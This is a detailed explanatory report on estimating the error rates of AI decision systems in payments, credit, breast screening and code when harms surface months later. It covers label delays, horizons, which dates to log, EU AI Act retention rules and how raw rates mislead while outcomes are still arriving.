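# Measuring the quality of AI decisions when the harm appears months later

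## Why the harm from an AI decision can take months to appear

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make or recommend large numbers of decisions, such as whether to approve a payment, grant a loan, clear a scan or refuse a claim. The operator can count these decisions as they happen. Counting the wrong ones is harder because the harm that reveals them often appears weeks or years later, and sometimes nobody ever records it. Measuring the system's quality therefore means estimating an error rate from outcomes that are late, incomplete or missing.

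An AI system can get worse without anyone noticing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that when the incoming data change, a model's performance may decline with no obvious failure, while the usual operational measures, such as processor and memory use, stay normal. For example, a fraud model can miss a new kind of theft while still returning its answers on time.

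### One payment, from approval to chargeback

Suppose a thief types a stolen card number into an online shop on 3 March and orders a laptop. Within a fraction of a second, a model gives the payment a risk score. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft's fraud-control system then approves the payment, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer. The bank that issued the card must also authorise it. Suppose the system and the bank both let this payment through. Microsoft's database sets the payment's fraud flag to "False" by default, and the flag stays that way until somebody supplies a reason to change it.

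That reason has to come from the cardholder, who needs time to realise that someone else has used the card. Say the cardholder reads the statement in April, does not recognise the shop and calls the bank. Under Visa's June 2024 dispute guidelines for merchants, the bank sends the dispute to the shop's card processor, which forwards it to the shop. The shop either accepts the loss or sends back documents to contest it. If the dispute stands, the bank forces the return of the money, called a chargeback. The flag changes to "True" on 2 May, sixty days after the model made its decision.

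Dispute rules limit part of this wait. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists a limit of 120 calendar days for every category of fraud dispute. The payment company Adyen also lists 120 days as the general maximum for cardholders, but up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as pre-orders and travel, where the buyer pays long before receiving anything. European law allows more time than the usual card-network limit. Article 71 of the EU's payment services directive, under the title *Rights and obligations in relation to the provision and use of payment services*, allows up to 13 months after the debit to report an unauthorised payment.

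US cardholders have 60 days from the first statement that shows an error to dispute it, and the bank must then resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, according to *What do I do if I dispute a charge on my credit card account?*, guidance from the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2020). A purchase made just after a monthly statement closes could therefore take six months to settle even if everyone follows the rules, with 30 days to reach the next statement, 60 to dispute and 90 to resolve.

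A fraud label is the recorded verdict on a case, either "fraud" or "not fraud". In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) say these labels often arrive one to six months after the prediction. They call the interval a "blind period", in which a model can deteriorate without anyone noticing.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured distribution of chargeback delays, which is more useful than a range. The data come from the payments group Ant International, whose model has 120 milliseconds to score a payment. Of the chargebacks recorded against payments made in April and May 2026, 64% had arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. That is sooner than the range in Sethi and colleagues would suggest, though about a third took up to three months longer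 than the first 30 days. The figures probably make chargebacks look slightly faster than they are, because Han and colleagues took their data on 26 October, when the oldest of these payments was under seven months old, and left out any chargeback that had yet to arrive. They would have missed, for example, a dispute over a holiday booked in April for the following winter.

A chargeback is also an imperfect verdict. Visa's guidelines mention cardholders who report fraud because the shop's name on the statement confused them.

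The delay affects decisions as well as their measurement. Li and colleagues observed that banks and manual reviewers working alongside Microsoft's system became less cautious whenever the number of recently reported frauds fell, and so let more fraudulent payments through. If reports fall only because they are late, banks and reviewers become less cautious even though fraud has not fallen.

### Delayed, censored and partial outcomes

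The laptop is a case of a *delayed* outcome: the label is on its way, and whoever waits long enough will have it.

An outcome is *censored* when follow-up stops before the outcome is known. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code that AI coding agents and human programmers had added to 215 open-source projects, and recorded when somebody first changed each line. Tracking ended on 31 December 2025, before anyone had changed most of the lines. Some of those lines will last for years and others may have needed a repair the following week, but they all appear in the data as unchanged.

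Outcomes are *partial* when some cases never get a label. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) notes that reliable fraud labels depend on investigations that take weeks to months, and that investigators have the resources to cover only some cases. A fraudulent charge can also stay unlabeled because the cardholder never reads the statement.

An overseer needs to know whether data on harm are delayed, censored or partial, because waiting solves only some of these problems. Delayed data eventually arrive, and censoring decreases if somebody keeps observing the cases, though this may be impossible once a customer has left or a study has closed. Waiting does not fill the gaps in partial data, and these gaps are rarely random, because people who report harm differ from people who do not.

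### The terms

A *harmful decision* is one that leads to a defined harm within a stated time, whether or not anyone has noticed it yet. The decision to approve the laptop payment was already harmful on 3 March, two months before the database showed it.

Operators usually judge decisions in batches. A *cohort* is all the decisions made in the same period, usually by the same version of the system, such as every payment approved in March. The *age* of a decision is the time since the system made it. The *horizon* is the age at which the operator finally judges it, perhaps 12 months. The *horizon error rate* is the share of the cohort's decisions that prove harmful by that age. If the March cohort holds 50,000 payments and 100 of them prove fraudulent within 12 months, its horizon error rate is 0.2%.

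*Maturity* is the share of a cohort's eventual harms, up to the horizon, that the operator has already observed. If 64 of those 100 frauds have come to light by the end of the first month, the cohort is 64% mature. But at that point nobody knows that the total will be 100. The operator sees 64 reports and has to estimate from other evidence how many more will follow.

Maturity is simple to calculate for a cohort whose horizon has passed. *Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (2011) covers 1.15 million women in England, Wales and Northern Ireland whose last routine screen fell between April 1997 and March 1998. It reports 555 interval cancers in the first year after the screen, 1,180 in the second and 1,311 in the third. With a three-year horizon, that cohort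 was 18% mature after one year and 57% mature after two. Fraud chargebacks at Ant International had passed 57% within the first month.

A *provisional label* counts a decision as good because nobody has reported any harm so far. Microsoft's default "False" is one, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses another. It searches project histories for changes whose descriptions contain words such as "bug" or "fix", and traces each repair back to the change that introduced the fault. Any change not linked to a repair counts as clean, even if it has a bug nobody has found. The study reports that code contributions from AI agents contain such faults less often than human ones, and suggests that a decline over time may reflect better models. That may be right, but the decline could also appear because people have had the least time to find bugs in the newest code.

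Provisional labels leave the overseer with two poor options, which Li and colleagues describe for Microsoft. If the longest delay a label can have is *L* weeks, transactions at least *L* weeks old are mature, and newer ones are only partly mature. The overseer can use only the mature data, which has reliable labels but shows the system as it was *L* weeks ago, when the fraudsters, and perhaps the model, were different. Including the recent data covers the right period, but its labels are still changing.

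Many organisations in effect wait for confirmed outcomes, even if they never planned to, and their own procedures lengthen the wait. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) counts both the labelling delay and the time that regulated institutions spend on quality checks and manual validation before they change their software. It warns that confirming a possible problem can take six months or longer after someone spots it. In the meantime, the system keeps making decisions, but governance procedures that rely on confirmed outcomes produce no assessment.

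Managers, auditors and regulators responsible for such a system therefore have to work out what they can know about its current error rate before the feedback arrives.

### How the wait differs from one use to another

How long the harm takes to appear depends on what the AI is used for. In *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026) followed 55,010 women screened for breast cancer at one UK site between 2017 and 2020. Screening found 463 cancers, and another 260 were diagnosed later as interval cancers, meaning before the next scheduled screening. Two human experts read each mammogram, but an AI reader would face much the same delay, because it depends on how tumours grow and when women return for screening.

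| Use | What brings the harm to light | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | The cardholder disputes the payment | Often one to six months (Sethi and colleagues); 95% of recorded chargebacks within 92 days at one company (Han and colleagues) |
| Breast screening | A cancer appears after a clear result | Median 728 days; about half in the third year (Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues) |
| AI-written code | Somebody has to change the code | Median 40 days to the first change, among lines that anyone changed, human-written lines included (Rahman and colleagues) |

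Some delayed harms are better evidence of a wrong decision than others. A chargeback is fairly close to a record of a wrong approval, but an interval cancer is much weaker evidence that a reader made a mistake. When specialists re-examined the earlier mammograms of the UK women with invasive interval cancers, they judged 87% of the images normal or benign even in hindsight. Only about 13% showed a cancer that the readers could be said to have missed. These missed cancers came to light at a nearly even pace, with 10 in the first year, 8 in the second and 10 in the third, so one year of follow-up would have caught just over a third of them.

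Counting only interval cancers also leaves out many errors. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* (2025) counted 1,601 delayed diagnoses in the Dutch screening programme. Readers had missed 62% of these cancers at one screening and found them at the next, so the errors came to light when the women returned. Only 22% were missed cancers that surfaced between screenings.

The figure for code is the weakest guide to harm of the three. Programmers change code for many reasons, and only 36% of the changes to agent-written code in Rahman and colleagues' data were bug fixes. The median also leaves out every line that nobody had changed by the end of 2025, which makes the wait look shorter than it is. Forty days is roughly how soon people return to code when they return at all, and defects probably stay hidden for longer than that.

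### Older fields with the same problem

Other industries dealt with late outcomes long before fraud models were in use, and manufacturing is the closest parallel. *Warranty data analysis* (Wu, 2012), a review of the field, describes claims that reach the database late because the manufacturer verifies them first, failures that nobody sees because the warranty has expired, and owners who never claim for a broken product. Warranty analysts learned to look for signs of a faulty design or production line in the first few claims.

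Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. They estimate the total claims for a recent year from the claims reported so far and from how quickly claims arrived for earlier years. The same practice can help measure AI decisions whose harm appears months later.

Public health agencies want to know how many people fell ill this week, but clinics and laboratories will keep sending in reports for several more weeks. Disease surveillance methods let them estimate this week's cases from incomplete reports and openly revise the estimate as the rest arrive.

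Survival analysis, which was developed largely for medical follow-up and the lifetimes of machine parts, studies the time until an event in a group where many members have not had the event yet. It lets an analyst include a loan that is still running, or a line of code that is still unchanged, for the time it has been observed, without discarding the case or counting it as a success.

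## Defining the error, the time limit and the records to keep

Before anyone can estimate an error rate, the operator has to decide what counts as an error, how long to wait for one to appear and which records to keep. These choices are hard to correct afterwards, because a date that nobody recorded at the time usually can't be found months later.

### Wrong decisions and bad outcomes

A list of defaults doesn't reliably show which loan approvals were wrong. A lender may make a sound decision to approve someone with a steady job and a clean record, who then falls ill and stops paying. The list also misses some wrong approvals, such as when an applicant invents an employer, the model fails to detect it, and the borrower repays every instalment anyway.

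Whether a decision is harmful, in the sense defined earlier, depends on what happened afterwards. A *wrong decision* is one that a competent reviewer with the same information would not have made at the time.

An operator can count harmful decisions from ordinary records, and the count measures how much damage follows from them. The count alone cannot establish whether a better system would have avoided the damage. Suppose a lender sets its interest rates on the assumption that 3% of borrowers will default. If it grants 10,000 loans, it should expect about 300 defaults even if every approval was right. If 500 borrowers default, the model may have misjudged the applicants or the economy may have worsened, and the lender cannot tell which from the number of defaults.

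Counting wrong decisions tests the system's judgement more directly, and nobody has to wait for the outcome. But reviewers must reopen individual cases, including those that ended well, and the count depends on how strict they are.

In breast screening, the two counts can be far apart. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists re-examined the earlier images and judged that 37 of the cancers (31%) had potentially been missed. They found nothing abnormal in the images for the other 82. In the UK review described earlier, the share judged missed was only 13%.

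Part of that gap may come from how reviewers define a missed cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists sorted 46 interval cancers into four grades. They called 17% false negatives, and another 22% had slight signs that they considered significant. The missed share is 17% or 39%, depending on whether the slight signs count. Reviewers may also find signs of cancer more easily when they know that one followed, so a fairer test would mix in images from women who stayed healthy.

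The operator also has to choose which harm to count, and the outcome in the database may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of models that predict the cost of a patient's care instead of medical need. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise costs and improve the patient's health, so an operator who counted high costs as harm would mark that decision as an error.

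The harm then needs a threshold. Under the Basel II banking rules, an account is bad if it ever falls 90 days behind within 12 months. Lenders could count an account as bad only when they write off the debt, but *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period* (Choy and Ma, 2011) warns that managers can manipulate write-offs to keep the figure low. The paper's threshold is instead the level of arrears from which most accounts do not recover. In its data, 55% of accounts 60 days behind had fallen further behind a month later.

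Choy and Ma also prefer definitions that people can understand. "Ever 90 days behind within 12 months" is clear, but "30 days behind six times within 12 months" is harder to interpret, and very few accounts would meet it. The word "ever" keeps borrowers in the count even after they catch up.

### Choosing the horizon

If the time limit is short, the operator gets a result while the model is still in use but misses the harms that appear later. A limit long enough to count nearly all the harms may end after the operator has replaced the model.

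A short horizon can also distort comparisons. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) gives rates for a sample of 248,023 mortgages on two paths, one through the US refinancing programme HARP and the other labelled "at-risk". The at-risk rate was 5.10% within three years and 6.56% within five, so a three-year horizon would miss 22% of the five-year total. The HARP rate rose from 1.24% to 1.91%, so the same horizon would miss 35%. The HARP rate was therefore 24% of the at-risk rate after three years and 29% after five, which makes HARP loans look relatively better at the shorter horizon. A short horizon could distort a comparison of two versions of an AI model in the same way if the errors of one take longer to appear.

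To choose a horizon, analysts usually take several old cohorts of decisions and plot the share that had proved harmful by each month after the decision. If most harms appear early, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. A sensible horizon is the point after which another month of waiting reveals very few additional harms.

The curve for chargebacks at Ant International is almost flat by the fourth month, which added only 5 percentage points to the recorded total. A 120-day horizon looks reasonable there, at least for ordinary purchases. The curve for the NHS interval cancers does not flatten, because the yearly count rose throughout the three years. The horizon for those cancers is three years only because the next screening is due then.

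Choy and Ma's simulated chart, drawn to resemble what analysts usually see, shows cohort curves that flatten at different ages and some that hardly flatten at all. Choy and Ma also object to applying Basel II's 12-month period to every product, since mortgages can take much longer to go bad.

A curve can also flatten and then rise again. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025), a tutorial that uses residential mortgages, reports a U-shaped risk of default, high for new loans and again near the end of the term. It suggests that new owners struggle with repayments at first, and that some borrowers later default on purpose while selling the property. A lender with only a few years of data could mistake the low-risk middle years for the end of the harm.

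It therefore helps to draw a second plot of the new harms at each age as a share of the decisions still exposed to harm. Those decisions exclude, for example, loans that borrowers have already repaid. Both plots are less reliable at the right-hand end because few decisions are that old.

Choy and Ma propose calculating the horizon instead of judging it by eye. They use the monthly chances of moving between levels of arrears to work out how long an account spends at each level on average. They add 5.9 months up to date, 7.6 slightly late, 1.2 at 30 days behind and 0.6 at 60 days, which gives a horizon of 15 months. The traditional method gave 12 months on the same data. An average is a doubtful horizon because the slower accounts fall outside it. Their total also includes time after accounts have recovered from 60 days' arrears, and time spent by accounts that close without ever getting that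 far behind.

Many operators set the time limit by custom. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) cites 6 to 24 months as the typical range in credit scoring. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes windows of 120 days or more as common in payment systems, and notes that they are based on experience and have no known error rates.

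One time limit may not suit every harm. Choy and Ma's examples of good definitions pair more serious arrears with longer periods: 30 days behind within 6 months, 60 within 9 and 90 within 12. They offer these as alternatives, but a lender could use all of them at once. The 6-month figure would give an early indication, and the 12-month figure would measure the more serious harm. A payment company could likewise judge ordinary purchases at 120 days and travel bookings at 540. If it used 540 days for everything, it would have to wait more than a year to judge purchases such as groceries.

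The operator should set the time limit before seeing the results and publish it next to every rate. *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019) points out that measuring the same loans over a different period changes the recorded movement between levels of arrears. If few borrowers seem to recover, the cause may be the borrowers, the market or a period too short for them to catch up.

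### The dates to store

Each decision needs several dates. The table uses the stolen card from the previous section, and supposes that the shop later wins its appeal.

| Date | In the laptop case | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 3 March, the model approves the payment | Working out the decision's age or placing it in a cohort |
| Harm | 3 March, the thief spends the money | Telling slow harm from slow reporting, or checking that the harm fell within the horizon |
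| Discovery | April, the cardholder reads the statement | Telling whether people are slow to notice or slow to complain |
| Report | April, the cardholder calls the bank | Telling the customer's delay from the operator's own backlog |
| Confirmation | 2 May, the flag changes to "True" | Estimating how many open reports will prove justified |
| Reversal | June, the shop wins and the flag changes back | Removing mistaken reports from the count, or explaining why an old rate has fallen |

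The harm from a loan may occur two years after the decision, whereas the harm from card fraud occurs almost immediately and nearly all of the delay is in confirming it. An operator that records only the decision and confirmation dates would see a long delay in both cases and could not tell that faster reporting would shorten only the delay for card fraud.

The record should also hold the model version, the score, the inputs, the action taken and any human override. Without the version, an operator cannot tell whether an update made decisions worse. The score shows whether the harmful approvals were borderline cases or ones the model rated as safe. The inputs should be saved as the model received them, because a customer's file changes, and a reviewer who sees only the current file cannot judge whether the decision was sound given the information available at the time.

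Recording the action taken matters because, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, an outcome is visible only for the option somebody chose. Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. And if a reviewer mistakenly approved a payment that the model recommended blocking, the mistake will look like the model's unless the database records the override.

The harm is usually recorded in a different database from the decision. *The warranty data you wish you had* (2026), advice from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, recommends using a unique identifier to link sales records with claims. The same kind of identifier can link a loan approval to a default. Operators also need to keep records of decisions that led to no harm, because they can't calculate an error rate without them.

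### What warranty databases leave out

Manufacturers have collected this kind of data for decades, and their databases show which gaps in the records cause problems. Wu's *A review on coarse warranty data and analysis* lists six dates for a product: manufacture, shipping, sale, failure, report and analysis. Manufacturers often have only some of them.

Manufacturers' records often lack the sale date. A washing machine may spend four months in a warehouse, where it cannot break down in use. A manufacturer that knows only the build date will count those months as use without a failure. A warranty claim usually supplies the sale date for a machine that fails, but the date may stay unknown for a machine that still works. Records of AI decisions can have the same gap. A bank that approves a credit card in March has nothing at risk until the customer starts spending, perhaps in June.

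Aggregated counts also lose information. An analyst may learn only that 40 claims came from products up to 30 days old and 25 from products aged 31 to 60 days. Other databases hold monthly claims without the ages of the products, or monthly sales without the day of each sale. The analyst can still estimate a pattern, but only by making assumptions about how claims arise. An AI operator that saves monthly totals and deletes the individual cases would have the same problem.

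Manufacturers do not hear about failures that happen after a warranty expires. Wu gives the example of a car warranty that ends after three years or 36,000 km. A car driven long distances leaves the warranty early, and the manufacturer does not know when, because it usually sees the mileage only when somebody makes a claim. Some manufacturers get the missing information by contacting a random sample of owners who have not claimed.

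Deadlines also distort the timing of claims. Drivers with a small oil leak may put off the claim until the warranty is about to run out. A plot of claims by vehicle age would then show a jump just before the limit, although the leaks had started much earlier. A surge of card disputes near day 120 could have the same explanation, so the analyst should look up the dispute deadline before choosing a horizon from the curve.

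A claim does not always mean that the product failed. Wu reports that, on average, technicians find no fault in 45% of the service faults reported for electronic products. Wu's earlier review lists missing accessories and poor manuals among the causes of claims. The confirmation date separates these cases from real defects.

Other companies' claim patterns are a poor substitute for a company's own missing dates. Milliman found no claim pattern that fits the whole warranty industry. For some products, most claims arrive in the fourth and fifth years, so a manufacturer that looked only at early claims could be tempted to offer a longer warranty just before the costs appeared.

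### Why snapshots matter

Wu describes two ways to handle claims that have not yet reached the database. The manufacturer can leave out the most recent claims, but it then loses the newest information. Or it can estimate the probability that a claim has reached the database after a given time, and correct for the missing ones. Analysts typically estimate this probability from historical data, so the operator needs to have kept that data.

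Many databases hold only the current state of each case. If each new label overwrites the old one, the database will show all 100 frauds in the earlier March cohort the following spring, but not that only 64 had been discovered by the end of the first month. Without that figure, nobody can calculate what share of the cohort's frauds was known after one month, or use that share to correct the count for a newer cohort.

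A monthly snapshot solves this. It needs only the identifier, the label and the dates for each decision, since the operator can store the inputs once. A log that adds a dated line for every change also works, as long as nobody edits the old lines. Storing a report date in the main record is less safe, because a clerk might clear that field when the shop wins its appeal. The history would then no longer show the fraud report, although it was in the data in May and affected the rate that managers saw.

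Snapshots also let an analyst test an estimation method on past data. The analyst takes the data as they stood on 30 April, estimates the final number of frauds, and compares the estimate with the 100 that turned up. Today's database includes information that nobody had in April, so running the same test on it would make the method look more accurate than it was.

### What the EU AI Act requires

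European law will require some of these records. The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, not for loans or medical scans. It does not mention the date of a harm or its confirmation.

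Technical standards may add detail. The German engineering association VDE describes a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, that covers which events to log for monitoring after release. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this standard nor its international counterpart was final.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 19* summarises the duty of providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will not always be enough. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period, and financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law.

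These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some of these products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment did not change the six-month minimum for deployers, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

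Keeping logs for six months is not long enough for many of the harms that the Act covers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. Half of the UK interval cancers described earlier took more than 728 days to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the records of most of those patients' scans a year or more before anyone had a reason to look at them. Six months would be long enough for nearly all of the chargebacks at Ant International, but Annex III does not count fraud detection as high-risk.

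A safer rule is to keep each record for the full horizon plus the time needed to receive and confirm reports. A lender with a 12-month horizon and a three-month confirmation process would keep records for at least 15 months. If data protection rules prevent the lender from holding an applicant's details that long, it may still be able to keep the model version, score, action and dates under a coded identifier. It could then calculate the horizon error rate, but a reviewer could no longer judge whether a particular approval had been wrong.

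## How raw error rates mislead while outcomes are still arriving

Suppose an AI system approves 10,000 applications a month, and 2% of those approvals prove harmful within 12 months. Each monthly cohort then contains 200 harmful decisions, but the operator learns about them gradually. 10% of the harms have surfaced by the end of the first month, 25% by the end of the second, 40% by the third, 52% by the fourth, 62% by the fifth and 70% by the sixth. The rest surface over the following six months.

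After six months, harms from the oldest cohort have had six months to appear, and harms from the newest have had one. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the error rate doubled after month three.

| Month of approval | Age in months | Share of harms surfaced | Known harms, 2% throughout | Known harms, 4% from month four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 70% | 140 | 140 |
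| 2 | 5 | 62% | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | 4 | 52% | 104 | 104 |
| 4 | 3 | 40% | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 2 | 25% | 50 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 | 10% | 20 | 40 |
| Total | | | 518 | 668 |

If the rate stayed at 2%, a dashboard that divides all known harms by all approvals shows 518 in 60,000, or 0.86%. The count is accurate, but the result is less than half the true rate because the labels are provisional, and some approvals now labeled harmless will later turn out to be harmful.

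A chart of the raw error rate by month of approval is even more misleading. The rate falls from 1.40% for the first cohort to 0.20% for the sixth, so the system seems to have become seven times better, although it has not changed.

Databases of armed conflict have the same problem. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly downloads of a widely used record of political violence. The version from 30 June 2024 listed 445 events in Africa for the week of 17 June. By December, the count for that week had grown to 870.

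### A worse version that looks better

In the last column, the operator installed a new version of the model after month three, and the true rate doubled to 4%. The new version's 30,000 approvals will eventually cause 1,200 harms, compared with 600 from the old version's 30,000. But only 300 harms (1.00%) have appeared so far from the new version, and 368 (1.23%) from the old, so a manager who compares these rates will conclude that the update cut errors by almost a fifth.

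The old version looks worse only because its approvals are three months older. By the end of its third month, 150 harms had appeared, a rate of 0.50%, so the new version's rate is twice as high at the same age. The new version's true rate would have to reach about 4.9% before it looked as bad as the old one on the dashboard.

The combined rate is 1.11% (668 harms in 60,000 approvals), so a manager who planned to act when it passed 2% would get no warning from it either.

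### Why growth keeps the rate too low

With steady volume, this problem shrinks as the system gets older. Recent cohorts become a smaller share of the total, and the cumulative rate slowly approaches 2%. If volume keeps growing, the rate never reaches 2%, because a large share of decisions is always recent.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Suppose the number of decisions grows exponentially at rate *r*, and a harm takes time *T* to surface. The operator can see that harm only if the decision is at least *T* old. In a system that has grown this way for a long time, the share of all decisions that are at least *T* old is exp(−*rT*). Averaging over the delays of all the harms gives:

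observed rate = true rate × E[exp(−*rT*)]

Here E means the average. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, where short delays are most common and a few are very long, the factor becomes 1/(1 + *rm*).

Take a volume that doubles every three months, which makes *r* about 0.231 a month, and a mean delay of four months. The factor is 1/(1 + 0.231 × 4), or about 0.52, so a true rate of 2% appears as 1.04%. Slower growth does less damage:

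| Volume doubles every | Factor | What a true 2% looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.52 | 1.04% |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 1.37% |
| 12 months | 0.81 | 1.62% |
| Never (steady volume, long run) | 1.00 | 2.00% |

The table also shows how a change in sales growth can look like a change in quality. If sales go from doubling every three months to doubling every twelve, the observed error rate rises from 1.04% towards 1.62%, even though the system makes the same share of errors.

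The factor depends on the spread of the delays as well as their mean. If every harm took exactly four months to surface, the factor would be 0.40 instead of 0.52, because no harm would appear early. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) uses a fixed delay for a quick estimate of this kind. If an epidemic doubles every two weeks and deaths enter the data three weeks after cases, the crude death rate is too low by a factor of about 2.8.

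### Early death rates in the SARS epidemic

Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2003, when the new lung disease SARS spread to 29 countries. They wanted to know the case fatality ratio, the share of people with the disease who die of it. Cases correspond to the AI system's decisions, and deaths to the harms.

Health officials first put the SARS death rate below 4% and later at 6% to 7%, according to CIDRAP News' *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (2003). On 7 May the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its estimate to between 14% and 15%, although that day's cumulative totals were 6,903 cases and 495 deaths, or 7.2%. The WHO explained that deaths typically came after several weeks of illness, so many of the people already counted as cases might still die, according to its statement reproduced in the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.N. Health Agency Puts Overall SARS Death Rate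 at 14-15 Percent*.

The gap was wider in Hong Kong. Thomas and Marks (2021), in *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, calculate a crude ratio there of 5.3% on 17 April and 17.0% at the end of the outbreak. Someone following the crude figure could have believed the disease was becoming three times as deadly.

The growth formula can correct such a figure if the growth rate and the delays are known. In *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009) divided Hong Kong's crude ratio by 1/(1 + *rT*), where *r* is the growth rate and *T* is the mean time from first symptoms to death. Using case and death counts up to 27 March and a mean of 35.9 days, they estimated a corrected ratio of 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. Their figure for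 the whole outbreak was 17.2%.

Thomas and Marks call that success "likely fortuitous". A constant factor corrects too much once growth slows, and the 35.9-day figure came from patients recorded up to 28 April, a month after the date of the estimate. The second objection also applies to AI systems, because an operator that launches a new product has no history of delays to put into the formula.

Outbreak data also contain an error in the opposite direction, which makes the death rate look too high. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that people with mild symptoms often never enter the database, so the recorded cases are unusually severe. An operator that logs every decision avoids this problem because it knows the total number of decisions.

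### This month's harms divided by this month's decisions

Some dashboards divide the harms reported this month by the decisions made this month. In month six of the steady example, 140 harms are reported and the ratio is 1.40%. After a full year of steady volume it reaches 2%, so it looks like a sound measure.

This rate becomes misleading when approval volume changes. Suppose that after that first year approvals drop to 5,000 in one month. Harms from the larger, older cohorts keep arriving, so the operator hears of 190 harms and the rate rises to 3.8%. If approvals rise to 20,000 instead, it hears of 220 and the rate falls to 1.1%. The rate is therefore too high when volume falls and too low when it grows. Under steady exponential growth, it is wrong by the same factor as the cumulative rate.

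The raw error rate also mixes harms from different versions of the AI. Suppose a new version replaced the old one after month three. Of the 220 harms that surface in month six, 60 come from approvals the old version made. The raw rate of 2.2% is therefore not the error rate of either version.

### Counting only mature cohorts or closed cases

If the operator in the example ignores every cohort that has not reached the 12-month horizon, it has no error rate to report until the end of month 12. The rate then stays at 2% until the end of month 15, when the first cohort approved by the new version reaches its horizon. By then that version has made 120,000 approvals at twice the old error rate. This measure is too low when a system is getting worse and too high when it is improving.

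The effect of incomplete outcomes depends on how fast the true rate changes. *Drift or Immaturity?* tested models that learned from past US mortgages and predicted the seven-year default rate of recent ones. Models trained on provisional labels predicted too few defaults, with a median error of 66% for data from 2006 to 2012 and 59% for data from 2013 to 2018. Models trained only on mature cohorts, whose seven-year outcomes were known, did worse, with errors of 78% and 116%. An error above 100% must be an overestimate, and this one probably arose because the mature loans in the later period included many from the housing crisis. Default rates changed tenfold in those years, so waiting for mature data would produce smaller errors in a calmer market.

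Another shortcut is to count only cases whose outcome is known. The WHO tried this for SARS and warned that it overestimated the fatality rate. Patients who died did so sooner than others recovered, so deaths were over-represented among the known outcomes.

Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, give an Ebola example with a mean of 9 days to death, 17 days to recovery and a doubling time of 20 days. If 70% of patients die, the crude ratio of deaths to all cases so far is about 24% too low, and the ratio among closed cases is about 5% too high. The second error is small mainly because death is so common in this example. With the same delays and a true rate of 2%, the ratio among closed cases would be 2.4%, about 20% too high. A lender that counts only closed loans can overestimate its default rate in the same way, because a loan may default within months but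 take years to repay.

### Precision, recall and accuracy

Many teams judge a model by three other figures. For a fraud model, *precision* is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, *recall* is the share of frauds that the model flags, and *accuracy* is the share of all payments that it classifies correctly.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The model flags 500 payments, including 120 of the frauds, and the company lets all 500 through so that it can observe the outcomes. So far, a quarter of the frauds have surfaced in each group, flagged and unflagged.

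| Measure | With final labels | With a quarter of frauds surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 24% | 6% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.1% |

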